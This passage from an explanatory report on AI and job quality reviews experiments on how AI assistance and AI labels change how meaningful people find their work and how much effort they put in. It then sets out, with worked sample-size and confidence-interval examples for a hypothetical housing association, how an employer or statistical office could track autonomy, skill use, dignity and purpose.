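The AI label made the rating fall by an extra 0.087 points, or about 0.07 SD. Comparing only the later ratings, adjusted for the earlier ones, gives a smaller effect of 0.05 SD. Neither country's result is statistically significant on its own. Even with the two countries combined, the 95% confidence interval for the larger estimate runs from almost zero to about 0.13 SD, so the effect is small and not very certain.

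The experiment also shows why a comparison group matters. Among Dutch participants who saw the human label, the rating fell by 0.47 points between the two questions, perhaps because judging three slogans about drinking water was less worthwhile than it had sounded. Among those who saw the AI label, it fell by about 0.55. Researchers who tested only the AI label might have blamed AI for the whole drop, which is about seven times the effect AI actually had.

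Participants noticed the label, so inattention does not explain the small effect on meaning. On a five-point scale, they trusted the AI's ability to write a good slogan 0.38 points less than a professional's. They also rated the slogans slightly less creative and persuasive when they thought AI had written them.

Only about half of the participants had jobs. The AI label lowered the meaning of the task by an estimated 0.15 points among participants without jobs and about 0.03 among those with jobs. This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect a stronger effect among workers.

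The effect on effort is larger. At the end of the survey, participants could suggest their own slogan, and about a quarter did. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. The drop was about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and about half a point in the United States, but this difference is too small to show that Dutch and American people react differently.

### Why one experiment found more effort

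An earlier experiment found the opposite. According to Nikolova and colleagues, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story by GPT-4, telling some that a human wrote it and others that ChatGPT did. Participants who saw the AI label rated the story as less authentic and less creative, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to read the ending. When participants then copied out text for a minute to earn the ending, those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words.

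One possible explanation is selection. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people drop out for different reasons. Only people who chose to go on did the typing. If the AI label put off some of the less interested readers, those who remained would have been keener on average, and would have typed more even if the label changed nobody's effort. The slogan experiment avoids this problem by counting everyone, including the three-quarters who wrote nothing.

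The two tasks also measure different kinds of effort. Someone writing a slogan competes with whoever wrote the others, and may see little point if a machine can produce them instantly. Someone copying out a story isn't competing with its author. People may therefore become less willing to add their own ideas to AI's work but remain willing to do a chore. Researchers could test this by giving the same participants both tasks and measuring everyone's effort, including that of people who decline.

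AI can also reduce effort by making further work less useful. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them improve their pictures quickly at first, but further work then improved the pictures much less than it would have without AI. Many illustrators chose to save time and accept a lower final quality. An employer who noticed only that they were spending less time on each picture could not tell whether they had lost interest or had stopped because more work would have added little.

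### Where the results agree and conflict

The table compares the experiments in which people did a task with those in which they imagined doing one. A dash means there is no result for that outcome.

| Experiment | AI condition | Compared with | Meaning | Enjoyment or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Access to ChatGPT | No access | – | Higher |
| Penn State | Copying from AI | Writing unaided | Lower | Higher, then lower on the next task |
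| Penn State | Developing ideas with AI | Writing unaided | About the same | About the same |
| Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues | Using AI | Doing the task manually | Lower | – |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Only approving AI's work | Sharing the creative work | – | Lower |
| Zhang and Amos | Prompting or mending | Imagined work without AI | Lower | – |
| Nikolova and colleagues | AI label | Human label | Slightly lower | – |

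None of the experiments found that AI made a task more meaningful. The loss of meaning was clearest when AI produced the work and the person copied or corrected it, and there was no clear loss when people developed their own ideas with AI's help. These findings held for professionals and members of the public, and for real and imagined tasks.

The results for enjoyment conflict. Professionals who pasted in AI's text enjoyed the task more compared with writing alone, while students who approved AI's stories were less satisfied compared with other ways of using AI. Besides these different baselines, the tasks also differ. Someone who writes memos for a living may be glad to get rid of one, whereas a student writing a story may most enjoy coming up with the ideas. If so, AI's effect on enjoyment depends on the task it takes over.

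Two experiments also got conflicting results on confidence because they asked about it differently. Noy and Zhang asked how skilled and effective people felt while doing the task, and this rose slightly, by 0.19 SD, though the rise could be chance. Yin's team measured people's confidence that they could do the task without AI, and this fell by almost 10% among the professionals who copied. A person can feel very effective with AI yet doubt that she could manage alone, so a survey about AI should ask both questions.

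In most of these experiments, AI took over writing or creative work, which people tend to like. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people like the grant writer at the cancer charity an AI system that fills in their expense forms, then measured how meaningful they find the rest of their week. The choice of tasks may partly explain why the experiments found no gain in meaning.

### From a short task to a real job

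Most of these experiments show how people react to AI in the first hour. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, which discusses the slogan experiment, notes that even small effects could add up if workers often see AI's output. They could also fade as people get used to it. Some outcomes may change differently from others, since people could stop enjoying a new tool but lose more confidence with each month they don't practise. An experiment could test this cheaply by paying the same people to do a short task every week for three months, with or without AI.

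The conditions of employment also differ from those of an online experiment. Noy and Zhang note that office workers depend on promotion rather than a bonus for each text, so they may want to show effort or develop a personal style, and ChatGPT is less useful for either. They also have colleagues who may admire or resent their use of AI. Someone who takes part in an online study can forget the task the same evening, but the Basel translator's confidence in her written French affects whether she would dare to look for another job.

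Better AI will probably change some of these results, but not all in the same direction. If people found judging the slogans less meaningful because they didn't trust AI to write good ones, the effect should shrink as AI improves. If they felt that nobody needed their contribution, the effect should grow. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't identify the mechanism, which could also be fear of losing one's job or having less chance to express oneself. Researchers could distinguish between the first two explanations by telling half of the participants that the AI's slogans had beaten a professional's in earlier tests. If this group finds the work even less meaningful than the other half does, distrust is not the reason.

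The most useful next step would be a randomised rollout at a real employer. A company that can't give everyone a new AI system at once could draw lots to decide which teams get it first. It could ask all the teams the same questions about autonomy, skill use, dignity and meaning before the rollout and every few months afterwards. It should draw lots for teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share tips and sometimes accounts. The call centre could have done this at almost no extra cost, since it introduced its assistant in stages anyway.

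Teams waiting for AI may find their work less meaningful just from knowing about it, as in Gans's model, and a rollout of this kind would miss that loss. The company should therefore ask its questions once before it announces the system, and include a similar office that will not get it.

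## Setting up indicators in a country or workplace

An employer that chooses at random who gets AI first still has to decide what to ask, how many people to ask, and what to do with the answers. The order of these steps matters. Once staff have the software, for example, the employer has to rely on their memories to find out how much autonomy they had before.

Suppose a housing association has 600 office staff who answer tenants' questions, schedule repairs and deal with rent arrears. It wants to introduce an AI system that drafts replies and suggests which case to handle next. It randomly chooses which teams get the system first, so that 300 people get it now and the other 300 wait a year.

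### Starting with a decision

The association should first name a decision that the survey could change. In a year it must decide whether the other 300 get the system too, and whether staff may ignore the system's drafts. Managers and staff representatives could agree now that the drafts will become optional if the system lowers autonomy by more than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Otherwise, either side could wait for the results and pick whichever of the twelve questions suits it. Even if the system had no effect and the answers to the questions were unrelated, there would be a 46% chance of at least one statistically significant change at the 5% level.

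The COPSOQ International Network's *COPSOQ III Guidelines and questionnaire* (2021), which accompanies a widely used questionnaire on stress and working conditions, advises employers never to start a survey unless they clearly intend to act on it. Staff should take part at every stage and have the right to see and discuss the results. They have little reason to answer another survey if they never heard what the previous one led to.

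The survey a ministry needs depends on what it has to decide. If it is choosing which occupations should get training money, it needs a sample large enough to report on each of them. If it is considering whether to regulate monitoring software, it could survey fewer people but would need to ask more detailed questions about the software.

### Choosing the questions

The top four rows of the table contain twelve questions. The other three rows help to interpret the answers.

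| Indicator | Instrument | How often | What a fall would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The four British task discretion questions, on effort, tasks, method and quality | Every six months | Staff have less say over their work | Tighter management lowers it too |
| Skill use | Two OECD statements, on using one's skills and learning new things | Every six months | The job draws on fewer abilities | People may not notice a skill fading |
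| Dignity | Three questions: does the manager respect you, does anyone explain decisions made with software, and could you get a wrong one changed? | Every six months | Worse treatment, or less protection from software | No national figures for the two software questions |
| Purpose | Eurofound's questions on useful work and work well done, and one on whether people would notice if you did the job badly | Every year | Staff see less point in the work or in their own part in it | Most answers start near the top |
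| Unaided skill | A short test without AI for a random group of staff | Every year | Ability or attention has faded | Expensive, and staff may feel threatened |
| Disagreement with the software | Records of rejected drafts, appeals and reversed decisions | Every three months | Better software, or staff who no longer dare to object | Records don't show which |
| AI use | Questions on type, hours and compulsion, plus software records | With every survey | Nothing good or bad in itself, but it helps to explain the other changes | Staff and software each miss some use |

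The twelve questions take about three minutes, at the roughly 15 seconds each allowed by the OECD's guidelines on measuring the working environment (2017). The OECD recommends writing them as statements with five possible answers, because a consistent format is easier for respondents. It also recommends asking about facts rather than feelings, so "I might lose my job" is better than "I am worried about losing my job". Each statement should cover only one thing, because someone who can choose her methods but not her speed can't answer a question about both.

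The association can use the five-point scale for all twelve questions because it is comparing its staff with one another. A statistical office that wants to continue an existing series should keep the original wording and answer options.

Employers can also start from a ready-made questionnaire such as COPSOQ, which is free, is available in more than 25 languages and covers influence, skills, meaning and recognition. They can compare their results with averages for the general population, but they have to keep the validated wording and would still need to add questions about AI. *An OECD survey of employee well-being*, by Siegerink and Murtin (2024), describes another standard questionnaire, which four companies in Japan have used.

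### Recording AI use by type

Because a yes-or-no question puts very different uses together, the association should ask separately about four types:

- The worker asks AI for help when she wants it.
- AI produces a first version, which the worker has to check.
- AI completes whole cases, and the worker handles the ones it can't.
- Software assigns her tasks, sets her hours or rates her work.

For each type, it should ask how many hours this took last week and whether the employer requires it.

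Official surveys have begun to ask which tasks workers use AI for. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* found that 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. The list separates uses that probably affect job quality differently. For example, 32% of workers had used AI to generate ideas, which many people enjoy doing themselves, and 27% had used it for administration.

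The Census Bureau also asked these users about the previous week. 24% had used AI every day, and 30% had not used it at all. The survey's adoption rate could therefore be reported as 55% (ever used), about 39% (used in the past week) or 13% (used every day that week). An employer should choose one definition before the rollout and keep using it.

### Taking a baseline and following the same people

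The association should run the survey before it announces the system, preferably twice, six months apart. Two rounds will show whether autonomy was already falling faster in one group than in the other. The association should repeat the survey in the same months each year, because a housing office's work in January, when boilers break down, differs from its work in June.

To follow individuals, the association has to link each person's answers across rounds, which makes it hard to promise anonymity. An outside organisation can hold the list of names and give the employer only group results. Or staff can create their own codes from details the employer doesn't know, such as the last two letters of their mother's first name and the day of the month she was born. Some will make mistakes with their codes, and the association won't be able to link their new answers to their earlier ones.

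The employer also has to withhold the system from the 300 staff in the comparison group until their scheduled start. If managers give the system to a few of those teams early because it seems to be working, the comparison group shrinks and may no longer resemble the staff who got it first.

### How many people a study needs

Random differences between people can hide a real effect or imitate one, and the smaller the effect, the more people researchers need. For two groups of equal size, the usual rule is:

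number in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size, and the rule gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance. For 80% of studies to find a significant difference, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which people round to 16/d².

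Detecting an effect of 0.07 SD, the size of the AI label's effect in the slogan experiment, takes about 3,200 people in each group. Detecting 0.15 SD, the size of the effect of AI safety supervision on expected job satisfaction, takes about 700. Supervision had a larger effect on ratings of dignity, 0.39 SD, which about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect. With 300 in each group, the association could detect a large change in dignity but would probably miss a small change in meaning.

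A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Staff don't always use the software they get, which shrinks the average effect. If the software lowers satisfaction by 0.15 SD among those who use it, but only half the group does, the average effect is 0.075 SD and the study needs about 2,800 people in each group instead of 700.

Surveying the same people twice helps if their answers are fairly stable. When the correlation between the two rounds is 0.6, comparing changes instead of levels cuts the required number of respondents by a fifth, from 700 to about 560. When the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier answers adds more noise than it removes. Adjusting for the earlier answers instead of subtracting them avoids this problem.

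### Working out the association's result

A year later, the average autonomy scores are as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 staff with AI | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| 300 staff waiting | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |

As with the accountants, the estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two groups' changes, here −0.2 points. The staff still waiting for AI lost 0.1 points, perhaps because a new director tightened procedures. With an SD of 0.9, this is an effect size of about 0.22.

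To estimate how far chance could have moved this estimate, the association needs to know how much individual changes vary. The correlation between rounds is 0.6, so the SD of the changes is 0.9 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or about 0.80. With a correlation of 1, the SD would be zero.

The average change in a group of 300 has a standard error of 0.80/√300, or about 0.046. The estimate is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is 0.046 × √2, or about 0.065. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to −0.07. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

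The whole interval is below zero, so the system probably reduced autonomy. The best estimate is also worse than the agreed limit of −0.15, so the drafts become optional. The true effect could still be as small as −0.07. The association should check the four autonomy answers separately before concluding that the drafts caused the drop.

If the association had questioned 300 different people from each group in the second round, the same scores would have been much less convincing, because the margin would have been 0.20 and the interval would have run from −0.40 to about zero.

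The interval widens because people in the same team share a manager and a workload, so their answers tend to change together. If teams have ten members and 5% of the variation in changes is between teams, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.05), or 1.2, and the interval becomes −0.36 to −0.04. It also widens when staff don't answer. If 70% respond to the first round and 80% of those respond to the second, only 168 people remain in each group, and the margin is 0.17 even before allowing for teams. This larger margin doesn't correct for the bias that would result if the people who dislike the system most are the ones who don't answer.

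### Answers given in fear

Staff who think their manager can see their answers may give safe ones. The OECD recommends that researchers question people away from the workplace and send online surveys to personal email addresses. The COPSOQ guidelines treat a response rate below 60% as a possible sign that workers aren't engaged in the process, and fear may be one reason.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much workers underreport threats and harassment by their supervisors, using a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded a share of the answers as "yes" whatever the worker said, so a recorded "yes" did not prove that the worker had complained. This raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45% from a base of 9.9%, and almost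 quadrupled reports of physical harassment from 1.5%. Friendlier conversation before the questions made no significant difference, and neither did leaving out the name of the worker's team.

The housing association could use the same method to ask whether a manager has ever criticised staff for rejecting an AI draft. Suppose the software records a random fifth of the answers as "yes" whatever staff say, and 36% of all recorded answers are "yes". The automatic answers account for 20 points. The other 16 points come from the 80% of staff whose real answers were recorded, so the true rate is 16/80, or 20%.

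This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 600 answers, the margin of error is about 3.2 points for a direct question, 4.8 points if chance decides how many answers become automatic, and 3.6 points if the software makes exactly 120 of them automatic. Most questions about autonomy are less dangerous to answer than questions about harassment, so the method is probably worthwhile only for the one or two most sensitive items. A simpler check is to send the same questionnaire to all staff, with a random half receiving it from the employer and the other half from an outside body. If the outside body gets worse scores, staff are holding back.

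### Indicators that managers and staff game

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Fortune (2026) describes this happening to measures of AI use. Amazon employees talked about "tokenmaxxing", or running up their use of tokens, the units of text in which companies count AI use. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Researchers who used these records to study job quality would have counted some people as heavy AI users when they were mainly trying to look busy.

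Managers can also distort satisfaction scores by asking staff for better ratings. Qualtrics' *Stop Employees from Asking for Good Ratings* (2019) describes a senior bank executive who asked the people reporting to him for better ratings because the current ones were reducing his pay. This is one anecdote from a company that sells survey software, but the incentive exists wherever bonuses depend on staff surveys.

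One sign of gaming is that scores jump soon after the employer attaches money to them, while resignations, sick days and answers to an outside survey stay the same. If the indicator is AI use, the number of drafts may double while output and reported hours don't change. The association can reduce the temptation to game the scores by keeping them out of managers' pay and using them to decide what to change in the system. It can also check a few items that people are unlikely to game, such as how many appeals staff won.

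### New wording and new survey methods

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the question to cover "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17% with the change. The new question included marketing, accounting and other uses that the old one had missed. Without knowing about the change, a reader would think AI use had surged within weeks.

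The way a survey is conducted can affect answers as much as its wording. The OECD describes an experiment by France's statistical office in which people answered subjective questions more negatively when they filled in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer visited, while answers to factual questions were broadly similar. If a ministry moved its survey online in the year that AI spread, work could appear to become less meaningful even if nobody's job had changed.

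A jump in every group at once, including people who don't use AI, usually points to a change in the survey. Researchers can measure the effect of that change by giving a random half of respondents the old version and the other half the new one for a single round. They can then adjust the earlier figures.

### One occupation hidden in the average

The housing association's average could also mislead. Suppose 60 of the 300 staff with AI deal with rent arrears, and the system now tells them what to offer each tenant. Their autonomy falls by 1.1 points, while the other 240 lose 0.1 points, the same as the staff still waiting for AI. The average fall across the 300 is still 0.3, but AI has reduced the arrears team's autonomy by a full point and had no effect on the others. Making the drafts optional for all 300 might not help the arrears team.

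With 60 arrears staff in each half, the margin of error is about 0.29 points, so an effect of 1.0 would be obvious but one of 0.2 would not. The association should therefore list the occupations it will report separately before it sees the results, and try hardest to get answers from the smallest ones. It should publish nothing for groups so small that a manager could guess who said what.

General social surveys can have too few workers to report on small occupations. A survey of 1,000 adults contains only about 500 workers, according to the OECD, so an occupation with 2% of the workforce would have about ten respondents. Labour force surveys are much larger and could report on such occupations if they included questions about the quality and meaning of work.

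### Data workers and others outside the sample

A staff survey reaches only people on the payroll. The system's drafts may also depend on people whom neither the association nor the developer employs directly, such as those who write example answers and rate the AI's output. Casilli and Tubaro argue in *What is AI Doing to Job Quality* that research on AI and job quality should cover these hidden data workers as well as AI's users. They describe a "fissured workplace", in which companies outsource work but keep control over how it is done.

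For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns about $11.75 an hour, so a survey that records only the hourly rate overstates their pay.

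The survey's other results cover the same features of work as the indicators in the table. On skills, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Just over a third thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, described low-paid people who are "not even treated as humans". The percentages are a rough guide, because the sample is small and the organisations behind the survey campaign for better conditions. Non-disclosure agreements also make these workers harder to survey, because some may fear that answering would break one.

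An employer can find out whom its survey misses by comparing its invitation list with the contractors it pays, and by asking its AI supplier who rates the AI's output and on what terms. It could make a survey of those raters a condition of the supplier's contract.

Statistical offices can change their survey questions to include more workers. An ordinary labour force survey may count a person who did two hours of online rating three weeks ago as not employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* proposed that the July 2026 survey of temporary and platform work ask about the previous four weeks and include people without a job at the time. The OECD advises asking whether people can choose the order of their tasks, instead of whether management lets them, so that self-employed workers can answer too. These changes do not help with data workers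 in other countries, because a national survey in the country that uses the AI does not reach them.

### What national surveys already provide

In the United States, the American Job Quality Study comes closest to what is needed, because it surveys the same people each year and includes many freelancers and other workers whom standard surveys often leave out. In 2026, Gallup found that 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly had quality jobs, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Selection could explain the whole gap, since people in quality jobs may be more likely to use AI in the first place.

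The third round, planned for 2027 according to the Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS*, will allow a better comparison by letting researchers compare people who started using AI after the 2026 survey with people who still don't use it. If 1,000 participants had started and 3,000 still never used it, and answers were as stable as the housing association's, researchers could detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. The results would still be limited because AI use was not randomly assigned and the study includes only one question on freedom over how to do the work.

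Other American surveys cover parts of the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, based on a 2025 survey, reports on job quality and generative AI, which a quarter of workers had used for their job in the previous month. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* explains that the Census Bureau surveys firms about how they use AI and whether it changes their number of employees. However, managers can't report how the remaining jobs feel to the people doing them.

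The most interesting new source is the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did over 24 hours. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding questions about AI. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions would run for two years from January 2027, subject to approval by the White House budget office, and that no other federal survey links AI use to a detailed record of activities. People would no longer have to remember how long a task took before AI. If the survey also asked how fulfilling each activity was, researchers could calculate weighted hours like those in the Korean study.

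### What official statistics would have to add

No regular official survey yet asks a large sample of workers about autonomy, skill use, dignity, purpose and AI in the same interview, and then repeats the questions with the same people. The monthly Current Population Survey, which provides the US unemployment rate, would be a good place to start because it covers about 60,000 households. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has proposed adding three monthly questions on AI to it, including whether people use generative AI for work and how often. A letter published by Senator Todd Young's office calls for extra surveys on AI and on the tasks people do. Both proposals would produce better figures on who uses AI, but the survey would also need questions about job quality to show how those people's jobs change.

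The OECD has a core set of four survey questions on pace of work, job insecurity, choice of methods and learning, which together take about a minute to answer. It recommends asking them every quarter or year, and running full surveys of working conditions about every five years. The core set leaves out dignity and purpose, so a statistical office interested in AI should add at least one question on each, and one on whether software assigns or rates the person's work.

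Labour force surveys would also have to put the job quality questions only to the workers themselves, even if this means calling back. In the EU's survey, often almost half of the answers come from another member of the household, who can report that someone has a job but not whether they can still choose how they do it. People who work long hours are the most likely to be out when the interviewer calls, and so to have someone else answer for them.

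Timing is a harder problem in Europe. The OECD's guidelines mention a plan to repeat each special topic in the EU labour force survey every eight years, so the 2022 module on job skills would not return until 2030.
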